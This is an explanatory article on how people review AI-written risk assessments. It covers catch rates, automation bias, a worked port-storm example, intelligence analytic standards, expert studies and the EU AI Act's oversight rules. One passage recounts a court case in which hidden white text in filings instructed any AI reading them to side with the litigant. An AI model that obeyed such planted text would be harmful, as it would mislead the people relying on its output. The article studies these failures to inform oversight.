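# Human review of AI-generated risk assessments: what must be checked, and how often reviewers catch errors

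## What it means to check an AI-generated risk assessment

An AI-generated risk assessment is a statement, produced wholly or partly by an AI system, of what could go wrong, how likely it is or how bad it would be. It may be a single number, such as a patient's chance of developing sepsis, or several pages of prose about a shipping route. The software is usually a decision-support system, which supplies information, a score or a recommendation while a person keeps the authority to act. Human review means that someone examines the output before anyone passes it on or acts on it.

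Reviewing AI output is a growing part of some professionals' work. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians moving from decision-maker to AI reviewer, so that instead of writing a diagnosis or patient message, they read one written by AI and accept, reject or revise it. In a clinic the same person often reviews the output and makes the decision, but in a large organisation a junior analyst may review it for a senior colleague who decides without ever seeing the raw output.

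### One assessment, from data to action

In this invented example, a storm is approaching a port, and the port authority must decide by noon on Thursday whether to close the harbour that evening. Closing early strands ships and costs money, but closing late could let a vessel break loose from its berth. The risk assessment passes through five stages, and a person can step in at each.

1. **Source data.** The port collects a wind forecast, tide-gauge readings, the list of ships due and the wind limits for its cranes and moorings. A technician who notices that the tide gauge froze at 3 a.m. can discard the reading before any model uses it.
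2. **Model output.** A forecasting model gives a 30 percent chance of gusts above 50 knots between 6 p.m. and midnight. A language model combines that score with the ship list and the port's rules, and writes a two-page assessment recommending that the harbour stay open until 9 p.m. Whoever writes the request can specify the right berths and hours.
3. **Review.** The duty analyst reads the two pages and can correct them, send them back or attach a warning.
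4. **Decision.** The harbour master can accept the recommendation, reject it, ask for another forecast, or choose something the assessment never mentioned, like closing only the outer berths.
5. **Action.** The port broadcasts its order. The harbour master can still reverse it, though every hour makes that more expensive.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives most weight to the stages when the system is running but its output has not yet taken effect. It calls this the critical window because an operator can still intervene. At the port, that window may be twenty minutes long.

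Now suppose the wind forecast was for an airfield eight miles inland. Every sentence in the assessment could be accurate about the airfield and still mislead the harbour master about the berths. Proofreading the two pages against their sources would not reveal the problem. To catch it, a reviewer has to check contextual relevance, which means checking whether the assessment applies to this place, date, population and decision, and whether it leaves out anything that would change the decision.

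### Why errors in prose are harder to see

The analyst cannot tell from one forecast of "30 percent" whether it is too low, but each forecast is a single claim in the same form, so the port can keep a record of how they turn out. Strong gusts should have arrived on roughly three in ten of the evenings on which the model gave about 30 percent. If they arrived on six in ten, the port has evidence that these forecasts are too low, even if nobody can say what went wrong on a particular night.

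The written assessment has no such record behind it. It may contain forty claims, of which thirty-eight are true, one is slightly wrong and one is an invented mooring limit. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as everything else, so a reader can't judge from a sentence's style whether it is true. A missing fact is even harder to catch, because there is no sentence to question. The paper also notes that a reader may rely on some parts of a text and reject others, so it is not enough to record only whether a person took the advice, as older research tended to do.

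One advantage of a written assessment over a bare score is that it usually gives reasons, which the reviewer can look up. The analyst who reads "gusts at the airfield" has a chance of noticing the mistake. Ibrahim and colleagues concede that there is still little direct evidence of harm from over-reliance on language models, partly, they argue, because researchers lack good ways to measure it.

### Four outcomes

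A recommendation can be right or wrong, and a person can follow it or not, which gives four possible outcomes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports all four for used-car pricing. In the study, 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars judged whether asking prices were reasonable or too high, with advice from a language model. Three automotive experts had settled the right answers beforehand, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right exactly 75 percent of the time. Used-car prices differ from storm risks, and the participants stood to lose nothing, but the same four outcomes can be counted in both settings.

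| Outcome | At the invented port | Share of the used-car decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Follow right advice | The harbour stays open, as a sound assessment recommended | 54.2% |
| Follow wrong advice | The harbour stays open on the strength of the airfield forecast | 15.3% |
| Reject right advice | The harbour closes although the assessment gave good grounds to stay open | 20.8% |
| Reject wrong advice | The analyst spots the airfield error and the harbour closes | 9.7% |

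Most of the field's terms describe one of these rows. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses "over-reliance" for accepting incorrect advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice. The tendency behind over-reliance is automation bias, which *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system that can persist even when other information contradicts the system. The tendency behind under-reliance is algorithm aversion, which leads people to reject automated outputs that were worth following.

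One bad outcome does not establish either tendency. If the port's system is right 95 times in 100 and the analyst cannot independently check a particular claim, accepting the claim may be sensible even if it turns out to be wrong.

Researchers also separate two kinds of error by what the system did. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, such as keeping the port open because the assessment wrongly recommends it. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the assessment never mentions that a gas tanker is due at eight and the analyst never thinks of it. An omission also belongs in the second row of the table if silence counts as an all-clear, though the analyst would hardly experience it as following advice.

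(Some experiments use a different fourfold split. They record the person's own answer first, then show the advice and see whether the person switches. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) takes this approach, under which over-reliance means abandoning a correct first answer for wrong advice. Someone who was already wrong and merely agreed with the system would not count. Figures from the two kinds of study are therefore not interchangeable.)

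### What a low override rate can hide

Organisations that want to know whether their reviewers are doing anything tend to have one number within easy reach, the override rate: the share of all outputs that reviewers change or reject, rightly or wrongly. Two other numbers would tell them more. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers flag or correct, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that they wrongly flag. If *w* is the share of outputs that are wrong, then

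override rate = *w* × catch rate + (1 − *w*) × false-alarm rate.

That equation has three unknowns on the right, so the override rate alone cannot determine the catch rate. Suppose the port's system produces 1,000 assessments in a year and 50 of them are wrong. One analyst rejects 40 assessments, all of them wrong. Another also rejects 40, but only 2 are wrong and 38 are correct, about the same result as picking 40 at random. Both analysts have an override rate of 4 percent, but the first has a catch rate of 80 percent with no false alarms, while the second has a catch rate of 4 percent.

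A high override rate is no more informative. In the used-car experiment, people overrode 30.5 percent of the advice. The shares in the table imply that they caught about 39 percent of the wrong advice and rejected about 28 percent of the right advice. They were correct 64 percent of the time, but would have been correct 75 percent of the time if they had accepted all the advice.

The experiment also shows how a manager could easily misread a change in the override rate. Some participants saw only the model's verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, each with an explanation. With the fuller display, the override rate fell from about 35 to 26 percent and the share of correct decisions rose from 61.8 to 66.9 percent. The catch rate, however, fell from 43.8 to 35.4 percent, though this drop may be due to chance. Mishra and colleagues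 conclude that the fuller display made people agree with the system more often, whether it was right or wrong. Since the system was usually right, agreeing more often led to more correct decisions, even though participants did not get better at finding its mistakes.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) describes the distinction using signal detection theory, which models how people tell a signal from noise. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is how readily the reviewer reports an error, given the same evidence of one. A memo telling the port's analysts to be more suspicious will probably shift their response bias, so they catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. To catch more errors at the same false-alarm rate, they need greater sensitivity, which might come from better information,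 more time or more knowledge of the harbour. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly separates how often people follow a recommendation from how well they distinguish one case from another.

Measuring how often reviewers catch errors requires knowing which outputs were wrong. This is difficult for risk assessments because a single outcome doesn't settle whether a forecast was right. A 30 percent forecast of a storm is not wrong just because the storm came, so a port that grades its analysts by whether a storm came will misjudge some of them. One way around this is to use planted errors, which are mistakes that testers put into an output to see whether reviewers find them. Experimenters have measured catch rates this way in several fields.

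### Where the ideas came from

Most of these worries are older than modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about industrial process plants and, to a lesser extent, flight decks. Bainbridge argued that engineers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, chiefly watching for rare faults and taking over when one occurs. But people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. When operators do have to take over, they must deal with an unusual problem using skills that have faded from disuse.

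A more basic difficulty is that a plant operator has to check the work of a computer that was installed because it does the job better than the operator, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". If the computer makes decisions faster and on more dimensions than a person can follow, the person can judge only at some "meta-level" whether those decisions look acceptable.

The half-hour limit concerns people watching a quiet display, so it does not apply directly to the duty analyst, who is reading a document. The problem of the impossible task applies in part. The analyst cannot recompute the storm model, but an analyst who knows that the berths are more exposed than the airfield has information the model lacks and can check that part of the assessment. Bainbridge recommended simulator practice and more investment in training, above all for systems that rarely fail. Bainbridge also warned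 against artificially raising the computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. This warning is also relevant to planted errors.

In the 1990s, psychologists studied the problem in pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised "glass-cockpit" aircraft fly scenarios that contained opportunities for errors of omission and commission. The researchers described automation bias as using automated cues instead of vigilantly searching for information.

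Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes a laboratory experiment in which 80 students performed a simplified flying task with 100 events that called for a response. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. They knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges and map were always accurate. On six events the aid stayed silent, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, against 0.18 for students without it. On six others the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these. On average, they guessed that the aid was about 81 percent reliable when it was in fact 94 percent reliable, so blind faith does not seem to explain their errors. The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68.

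Skitka then tested three remedies on another 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Neither adding a second crew member nor putting the word "Verify" next to each directive affected either kind of error. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six under ordinary training to 2.59, but did not change omission errors. The participants were students earning course credit, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how often professionals make these errors.

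*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on automation bias and on complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system poorly. Researchers had usually studied the two separately, but the review explains both in terms of attention. It found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. On this account, an analyst who skims a storm assessment while answering three phones is not necessarily lazy or credulous, but has limited attention and gives it to the tasks that seem to need it more.

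### Three views of human review

People now disagree about what an organisation should conclude from all this. There are three overlapping views, and the introduction to the EDPS paper includes elements of each. The first is that a trained decision-maker who knows the situation and is accountable for the result is the right safeguard against a faulty assessment. The second is that review gives false assurance, because people tend to approve what the system produces while everyone else assumes that somebody has checked it. The third is that review can work, but only if an organisation designs it for the particular task and then tests its reviewers. Ideally, the tests cover under-reliance as well as over-reliance, as *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) suggests.

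## What has to be checked before anyone acts

People who disagree about whether to trust human review may have different jobs in mind for it. Hopkins, who has a background in operational risk and investigations, complains in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* that the words "human review" on a risk register show only that somebody was involved. The reader still doesn't know what that person could see, what they were supposed to verify, or whether their approval stayed attached to the document the organisation eventually used.

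For a written risk assessment, the job comes down to five checks:

1. Trace each factual claim to a source that supports it.
2. Check how old and how reliable the source is.
3. Check the reasoning, including any stated probability.
4. Check contextual relevance: whether the assessment fits this place, date, population and decision, and what it leaves out.
5. Check that the version somebody approved is the version people use.

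A reviewer can apply all five checks to the storm assessment from the invented port. The airfield forecast gives a 10 percent chance of gusts above 50 knots between 6 p.m. and 9 p.m., and a 30 percent chance by midnight. The port's storm plan calls for closure when the chance of such gusts exceeds 20 percent. The assessment therefore recommends staying open until 9 p.m., which is wrong even though every factual statement in the assessment is true.

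### Tracing claims to sources

The duty analyst checks the numbers first. The 10 and 30 percent figures are in the forecast, and the 20 percent limit is in the storm plan. This takes a few minutes because both documents are at hand. Checking an assessment with forty claims and no references could take the whole morning.

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist or because it doesn't support the claim. For instance, a mooring manual that gives a limit for steady wind doesn't support a claim about gusts. So the analyst has to confirm that the source exists and read the cited passage.

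Some sentences, such as "Conditions should be manageable until 9 p.m.", are judgements and have no source to find. The US intelligence community's Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), tells analysts to distinguish underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. A language model may combine all three in one fluent sentence, and the reviewer then has to separate them before checking anything.

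The analyst also needs to see everything the model received. Hopkins describes *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*, in which a litigant hid tiny white text on a white background in court filings. Most of it instructed any AI system that processed the filings to agree with the litigant. The Connecticut court was not using AI to decide the matter, so the instructions had no effect, but a person reading the filings on screen would not have seen text that software would have parsed.

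### Age and reliability

The forecast dates from 5 a.m. The weather service will issue another at 11, an hour before the harbour master has to decide, so the analyst makes a note to check it then. If nobody had noticed that the tide gauge was frozen, the assessment could have shown an outdated reading with a current timestamp.

A source's reliability should be judged by its record in similar conditions. A weather service whose forecasts for an airfield have been accurate is a good source about that airfield, but not necessarily about a harbour. ODNI lists other factors that affect a source's quality, including completeness, possible deception, access and motivation. A weather service seldom has a motive to mislead a harbour master, but a shipping agent who reports that a vessel is ready to sail might have one.

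### Reasoning and stated probability

The argument is logically consistent. Ten percent is below the port's limit and 30 percent is above it, so the port can stay open through the early evening and then close.

A worse draft could quote its source correctly and get the arithmetic wrong. Suppose the forecast had given a 5 percent chance of dangerous gusts in each of six hours, and the model had reported a 5 percent chance for the evening. If the hours were independent, the chance of dangerous gusts in at least one of them would be

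1 − (1 − 0.05)⁶ ≈ 0.26,

or 26 percent, which is over the limit. Windy hours tend to come together, so the true figure would probably be lower than that, but 5 percent would still be too low.

Reviewers also need to check what an assessment means by its probability words. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) defines "unlikely" as 20 to 45 percent. *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the UK's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), defines it as roughly 25 to 35 percent and uses "realistic possibility" for about 40 to just under 50 percent. A 40 percent chance of a ship breaking loose is therefore "unlikely" on the US scale but a "realistic possibility" on the British one. A language model trained on text from both countries could use either scale or a looser one.

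Both bodies also separate likelihood, which is how probable the event is, from confidence, which is how sound the basis for that estimate is. PHIA has analysts rate confidence as high, moderate or low after considering the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. At the port, the harbour master has more reason to wait for the 11 a.m. update if a 30 percent figure is the average of weather models that disagree widely than if several models agree on it.

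The storm plan's limit also rests on reasoning. If closing the port costs *C* and an accident in dangerous gusts costs *L*, closing is cheaper on average when the chance of an accident exceeds *C/L*. Suppose, crudely, that dangerous gusts always cause an accident if the port is open and never do if it is closed. A limit of 20 percent then implies that an accident costs five times as much as a closure.

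### Whether the assessment fits the decision

So far the analyst has found nothing wrong, and a reviewer who stopped here would approve the recommendation in good faith.

The first problem is that the forecast is for the inland airfield, which a ridge shelters. The harbour pilots say that in a south-westerly, gusts at the outer berths are about ten knots stronger than at the airfield. If they are right, a 40-knot gust at the airfield means about 50 knots at the berths. The forecast gives a 35 percent chance of 40-knot gusts at the airfield before 9 p.m. The port's own rule calls for closing the berths if applied to the wind there.

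The period is also wrong. Tugs need two hours to clear the outer berths, so if the port closes at 9 p.m., they will be working during the part of the evening when most of the danger is forecast.

At a port, the population is the ships. The 20 percent limit may suit container ships but may be too high for the gas tanker due at eight. If an accident involving the tanker would cost fifty times as much as a closure, *C/L* gives a limit of 2 percent, and even the airfield's 10 percent is more than enough to justify closing the port. In a hospital, the population is the patients, and a sepsis score developed on adults may not suit a children's ward.

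Reviewers must check whether the assessment answers the decision-maker's question. The harbour master wants to know what to do about the harbour this evening, but the two-page assessment covers only whether the chance of gusts above 50 knots exceeds the limit. It compares an open harbour with a closed one and leaves out the option of closing only the outer berths, which might avoid most of the danger at a fraction of the cost. An accurate answer to a related question is easy to accept because a fact-checker will find no errors in it.

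The analyst should also ask which assumptions come from elsewhere. Here the damaging one is that wind at the nearest official weather station is close enough to wind at the berths, which might be reasonable on a flat coast. The assessment never states this assumption, but the recommendation doesn't follow from the forecast without it. ODNI wants authors to state an assumption when it is the "linchpin" of an argument, and to explain what happens to the judgement if the assumption is wrong. A reviewer could at least ask a human author about an unstated assumption. A language model will also answer, but its answer may be a plausible reconstruction rather than a record of how it arrived at the text.

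The reviewer also has to check for local facts that nobody gave the AI. The storm plan correctly records that the port owns two tugs, but one of them went into dry dock on Tuesday. The analyst heard this from the tug's skipper at breakfast. With only one tug working, clearing the outer berths will take four hours tonight.

A reviewer can't look up everything that might matter, so it may be most useful to ask what finding would reverse the advice. The forecast gives a 20 percent chance of airfield gusts above 45 knots before 9 p.m. So, leaving the tanker aside, the advice reverses if the outer berths are more than five knots windier than the airfield. The analyst needs only some evidence about whether the difference is bigger than five knots, not the exact wind at the berths. If no plausible answer to a question would change the decision, the analyst can spend the time on something else.

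The pilots might be wrong. Their estimate of "about ten knots stronger" may be based on two memorable nights, and an analyst who overturned every forecast on such evidence would soon reject good advice. Past readings from a wind gauge on the breakwater would be better evidence.

All of this depends on information from outside the output. Two ports might each be eight miles from the same airfield, one behind a headland and the other open to the sea, with the same rules and the same ships due. If the model receives identical inputs for both, it may well write the same two pages for each, even though staying open is right at only one of them. An analyst who relies on the pages alone can't tell which port they are looking at. The word "airfield" is a clue only to someone who knows where the airfield is and what lies between it and the port.

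Even a document that looks authoritative should be checked for accuracy against an independent source. In *Arbuckle v Tanner*, as Hopkins recounts it, AI-generated court transcripts carried a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature, although she had neither transcribed nor certified them. Opposing counsel obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies, and contacted the transcriber. Rereading the false transcript more carefully would probably not have revealed that it was false.

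### The approved version

Suppose the analyst rewrites the assessment at 11:20 to recommend closing the outer berths from mid-afternoon and emails it to the harbour master, who instead opens the earlier attachment from 10:40. The port then acts on an error that the review had already caught. The same thing can happen without human error if a new forecast makes the software regenerate the text after the analyst has approved it.

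In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), a lawyer petitioned Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal to review an order that set aside a default. The petition cited a case that did not exist and real cases that did not support its argument. The court dismissed the petition and demanded an explanation. The lawyer replied that AI software normally writes his first draft, and that he then verifies every citation and revises the text. He said he had done so this time and removed the false citations, but had then made his final edits to the wrong file and submitted the AI's original draft. The court held that filing the wrong draft did not excuse the failure to verify the citations, and referred him to the Florida Bar.

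The lawyer also gave the court the corrected draft. The judges noted that it still left out the controlling law, settled since at least 1979, under which they had no jurisdiction to hear the petition. Even on the lawyer's own account, the review had removed the false citations but missed the law that decided the matter. Checking the draft's citations could not have revealed the omission, but a search for cases against the petition would have. The promised remedy was to confirm in future that the right draft was going out, which would not catch law missing from that draft.

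Hopkins, who discusses the same case, wants approval tied to a specific version so that later changes are visible. That would have helped at the port, but in Florida the petition to the court would have been tidier and still had no chance of success.

### How the list compares with professional standards

Intelligence agencies have had written rules for this kind of document for about twenty years. The Belfer Center (2024) traces Directive 203 to a reform law that incorporated findings from the US commissions on the September 11 attacks and on weapons of mass destruction. ODNI first issued the directive in 2007. The current text dates from January 2015 and has since had technical amendments about annual training and the office that hears complaints about bias or political pressure. *IC Analytic Standards*, a page on the community's website, records a further approval of the standards in June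 2023. The UK's Common Analytical Standards, from PHIA (2025), are shorter and leave each organisation to add detail. Both the directive and the UK standards use "customer" for the person who will use the analysis.

| Check | ODNI, Directive 203 | PHIA, Common Analytical Standards |
|---|---|---|
| Claims and sources | Identify the sources and methods behind judgements | Keep a fully referenced version for audit |
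| Age and reliability | Describe factors such as age, access and possible deception | Consider coverage, credibility, age and possible deception |
| Reasoning and probability | Use a fixed set of probability terms; assess alternative hypotheses | Use the Probability Yardstick; evaluate differing hypotheses |
| Fit with the decision | Address issues relevant to the customer; name indicators that would alter judgements | Address the question posed; conceive of information that would contradict the hypothesis |
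| Approved version | No direct equivalent | No direct equivalent |

Directive 203 closely matches the checks on sources and probability. Its nearest equivalent to the version check is a remark that the customer should receive the message "the analyst intended to send", but that passage is about clear writing, not file control.

The standards give too little guidance on checking whether an assessment fits the decision a port has to make. The Cipher Brief published a complaint that Directive 203 lists relevance to the decision-maker fifth of nine tradecraft standards, on the sixth page of eight, so some readers may conclude it is not a primary concern. The order of a list is weak evidence of priorities, though, and the directive does call for analysis of implications and of "factors affecting opportunities for action". The British text is more direct: a product should refer explicitly to the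 customer requirement it responds to. The UK government's *The Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* also calls for analysts to understand the decisions the customer needs to make. Neither set of standards explicitly calls for checking whether evidence about one place holds in another, perhaps because an experienced human analyst might do that without prompting.

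Both sets of standards mainly address the person who writes the analysis. Directive 203 also requires agencies to regularly evaluate their products against the standards, but it does not describe a review in which someone other than the author reconstructs a text's assumptions before anyone acts on it.

Rules on AI are newer and less settled. Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), keeps staff accountable for analysis and decisions that draw on AI and requires that they be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" AI-derived findings when appropriate. Agencies must tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless operational or security reasons prevent it. When relevant, AI systems must allow staff to follow Directive 203. A separate sourcing standard from December 2024 covers how to cite AI-generated reporting, including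 the output of generative systems, according to Federal News Network.

Directive 505 takes its risk-management rules from a 2024 presidential memorandum, NSM-25, and its companion framework. In June 2026, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that a new memorandum rescinds and replaces NSM-25, and ExecutiveGov reported that the associated guidance was also rescinded. ODNI still listed Directive 505 in mid-July. In March, Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reported that a new policy framework and standards were in preparation. The CIA already uses language models to summarise large volumes of open-source material for its analysts, according to The Cipher Brief.

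The UK's Common Analytical Standards do not mention AI, so only their general requirements apply to AI-generated assessments. The International Association of Law Enforcement Intelligence Analysts (IALEIA) addresses AI explicitly in its *Intelligence Analysis Standards* (2026), which requires human oversight of AI tools, documentation of the model's limitations and attention to automation bias. IALEIA also asks that AI-assisted work be reproducible and auditable. It wants analytical products to be "bespoke", which is closer to contextual relevance than anything in its paragraph on AI.

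### What experts found in AI-written risk analyses

In two studies, specialists reviewed risk analyses written by language models. The models are now old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems, but the reviewers' observations are more informative.

Esposito, Palagiano and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Words*, worked with an Italian security company that had archived more than 50 finished risk analyses. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 357 samples from 58 scenarios. In one of the company's scenarios, in-house programmers have released a login application without testing it, and the analyst has to name the threats and vulnerabilities. The models worked alone or with retrieval, which supplies passages from regulations and standards along with the question. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the company's past cases. Human experts analysed the same samples for comparison.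 The paper's table of participants lists two, with five and three years' experience. Three more senior people, with 15 to 45 years' experience, reviewed everything and could extend the answer key when an analysis revealed a real risk that the finished document had missed.

| Who wrote the analysis | Accuracy | Precision (share of reported risks that were real) | Recall (share of real risks reported) | Scenarios with a newly found risk |
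|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0% |
| Models alone | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 18% |
| Models with retrieval | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 52% |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0% |

Esposito and colleagues conclude that models can uncover risks that people overlook. The last column supports this, since the reviewers accepted those risks as genuine. But GPT-3.5 with retrieval, which found new risks most often, had a recall of 1, and its accuracy and precision were both 0.47. Those figures are possible only if it flagged every scenario as risky, including all the safe ones. A model that does this will sometimes flag a risk that others missed, but the reviewer still has to separate the real risks from the false alarms.

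The reviewers also judged whether each analysis was "actionable", meaning that a reader could understand the threat and act on it. They gave that label to 87 percent of the analyses by the models alone, even though about half the risks those models reported were not real. They gave it to none of the human analyses and none of those by the fine-tuned model, which was by far the most accurate of the models. The rating did not measure correctness, since a harbour master could understand and act on a clear recommendation even if it was based on the wrong wind.

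Reviewing an analysis took about 38 minutes, while writing one took a model roughly 14 minutes and a person three hours. Even with review, using a model saved time, at least for short scenarios with an answer key.

The other study, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (Gültekin, Lilja and colleagues, 2025), had 12 safety and cybersecurity experts, with about 15 years' experience on average, assess a system for autonomous forestry machines. The researchers ran Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on local hardware to keep confidential data within the project. The model could retrieve from 33 documents, including a finished risk assessment from the railway sector as an example to follow. Each expert spent 10 to 15 minutes putting their own questions to the model and also evaluated a complete risk assessment it had generated.

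None of the 12 considered the document trustworthy. Eight found inaccuracies, such as risk scores that looked arbitrary and had no clear rationale. Nine found information missing, including a description of the system, a diagram of it and the hardware the software ran on. The document also didn't name an owner for each asset, which a proper assessment should do.

Five experts found parts of the document too generic. Much of what they criticized was true, but it would have been about as true of a warehouse. The document listed assets like "Software Component", which almost any system has, but left out what this system did, such as navigating a drone. It described attacks by "unauthorized users" instead of by an attacker with a reason to target forestry machines. It also assigned each threat to a single machine, although the machines were connected and one attack could affect several.

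Seven of the 12 experts still thought that elements of the document, such as the threat actors and attack scenarios, were correct, and six considered it useful and relevant to the project. One pointed out that generic entries can remind specialists of obvious risks they might otherwise skip. Ten said they would use the tool to support their work, and nine saw value in having it criticise an assessment that a person had already written.

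Gültekin and colleagues collected opinions and did not plant errors, so nobody knows how many faults the 12 experts missed. A stronger model would presumably write a better document from the same files, but it could not describe hardware that no file mentioned unless it asked somebody or guessed. The reviewers all worked within the project, so they could compare the document with machines they already knew something about, which many reviewers cannot do.

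## The case for relying on a trained human decision-maker

People who trust human review start from the kind of knowledge that the forestry experts had of their machines. A reviewer who forecasts storms less accurately than the model on average can still be useful if the two make mistakes on different evenings and the reviewer can tell which forecast to trust on a given evening.

The port's analyst knew that one tug was in dry dock. The port could have given the model that fact, but only after somebody realised that the skipper's remark at breakfast mattered to the assessment, and realising this is a large part of the review. The EDPS makes a similar argument about self-driving cars, which may depend on road markings that are missing or damaged. Human judgement then becomes essential, it argues, but can help only if the person has time to react and an interface that helps them step in. The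 human advantage shrinks as organisations connect models to more of their own records, such as a daily dry-dock schedule.

A person can also question the terms of the assessment. The harbour master may decide that 20 percent was the wrong limit, or that the port should take in a damaged ship whatever the limit is. A language model can produce such objections too, but it has no authority to change the port's priorities. In war, some people value human involvement partly because it slows decisions to strike. Ruben Gallego, a US senator and Marine Corps combat veteran, told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that once AI takes humans out of the decisions leading to a strike, "it becomes easier to kill people", and therefore easier to go to war. This argument would hold even if the human were no more accurate than the software, but delay also does harm when the strike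 is justified.

A human decision-maker can also be held responsible. *Better together*, a study of human oversight under the EU's AI Act, reports a claim in the literature that oversight makes a natural person accountable where the AI system has no legal liability. For example, the Florida court could refer the lawyer who filed the wrong draft to the state bar, an option it did not have for his software. The study also reports claims that people reduce error and bias, and that they bring empathy and attention to individual circumstances.

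Holding a person responsible gives injured people someone to question afterwards, and it may give the decision-maker a reason to read more carefully beforehand. Only the second effect bears on how often reviewers catch errors. A country might want a named officer responsible for every air strike even if that officer never caught an error. A court can also hold the software company liable, but the company doesn't make the individual decisions, such as whether to keep a harbour open when a gas tanker is due. The argument is much weaker if the named person had no real chance of finding the error, because then the organisation has only decided in advance whom to blame.

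A person can also refuse an order. Engineers can build software that blocks some requests, but whoever controls the software can change that setting for every copy at once. When an order needs the cooperation of many officers, each of them has a chance to refuse.

### What Stanislav Petrov knew

Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people who want a "human in the loop" for nuclear weapons are presumably picturing someone like Stanislav Petrov. Keating, who is sceptical of the idea, says it motivated a 2024 joint statement in which the United States and China opposed giving AI systems the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

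Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was on duty at a bunker near Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983. The satellite warning system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Petrov judged that the alarm was false. Keating writes that Petrov decided not to alert his superiors, but in Petrov's later accounts he telephoned them and reported a malfunction. Investigators later attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

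Petrov couldn't see the reflection or recompute the satellite's signal, but he asked whether what looked like five launches made sense as an attack, which is close to a contextual relevance check. He had learned to expect that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, since a handful would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He also knew that the warning system was new, and he suspected that the military had rushed it into service. Ground radar, a separate source, had not confirmed any missiles.

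Stanislav Petrov said in interviews that he had been far from certain the missile alert was false. His main reason for doubting it was that it showed only a few missiles. An engineer could have written that reason into the software as a rule, but nobody had. The decision to retaliate belonged to the Soviet leadership. Petrov's role was to review the alert, and he stopped a false one from being reported to them as real.

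Petrov is famous because he was right, but an officer with the same doubts about a new system might have dismissed a real warning. A single success can't show how often that would happen. The usual counterexample is the cruiser USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

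### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts this view into law for systems it classes as high-risk, and divides the work between providers, who develop a system, and deployers, who use it. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. The people assigned to oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

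They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the article calls automation bias. The article singles out systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions, which would include most of the systems discussed here. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) observe in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and that its legislative history doesn't explain why. Being aware of a bias doesn't always help people resist it, since explaining errors of omission to Skitka's students did not make those errors less common.

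Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers have a matching duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Where deployers control the input data, they must also make sure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. This input data duty is the closest the Act comes to addressing the airfield problem. If the port's system were high-risk, feeding it a forecast for the wrong place could breach the duty even if the analyst never noticed. But the system probably isn't high-risk. The infrastructure examples in the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* are road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Its other examples include credit scoring, some medical software and police assessments of who may commit a crime.

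Article 14's strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

None of the EU AI Act's high-risk duties applies yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but an amendment this year postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The duties were delayed partly because the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to comply.

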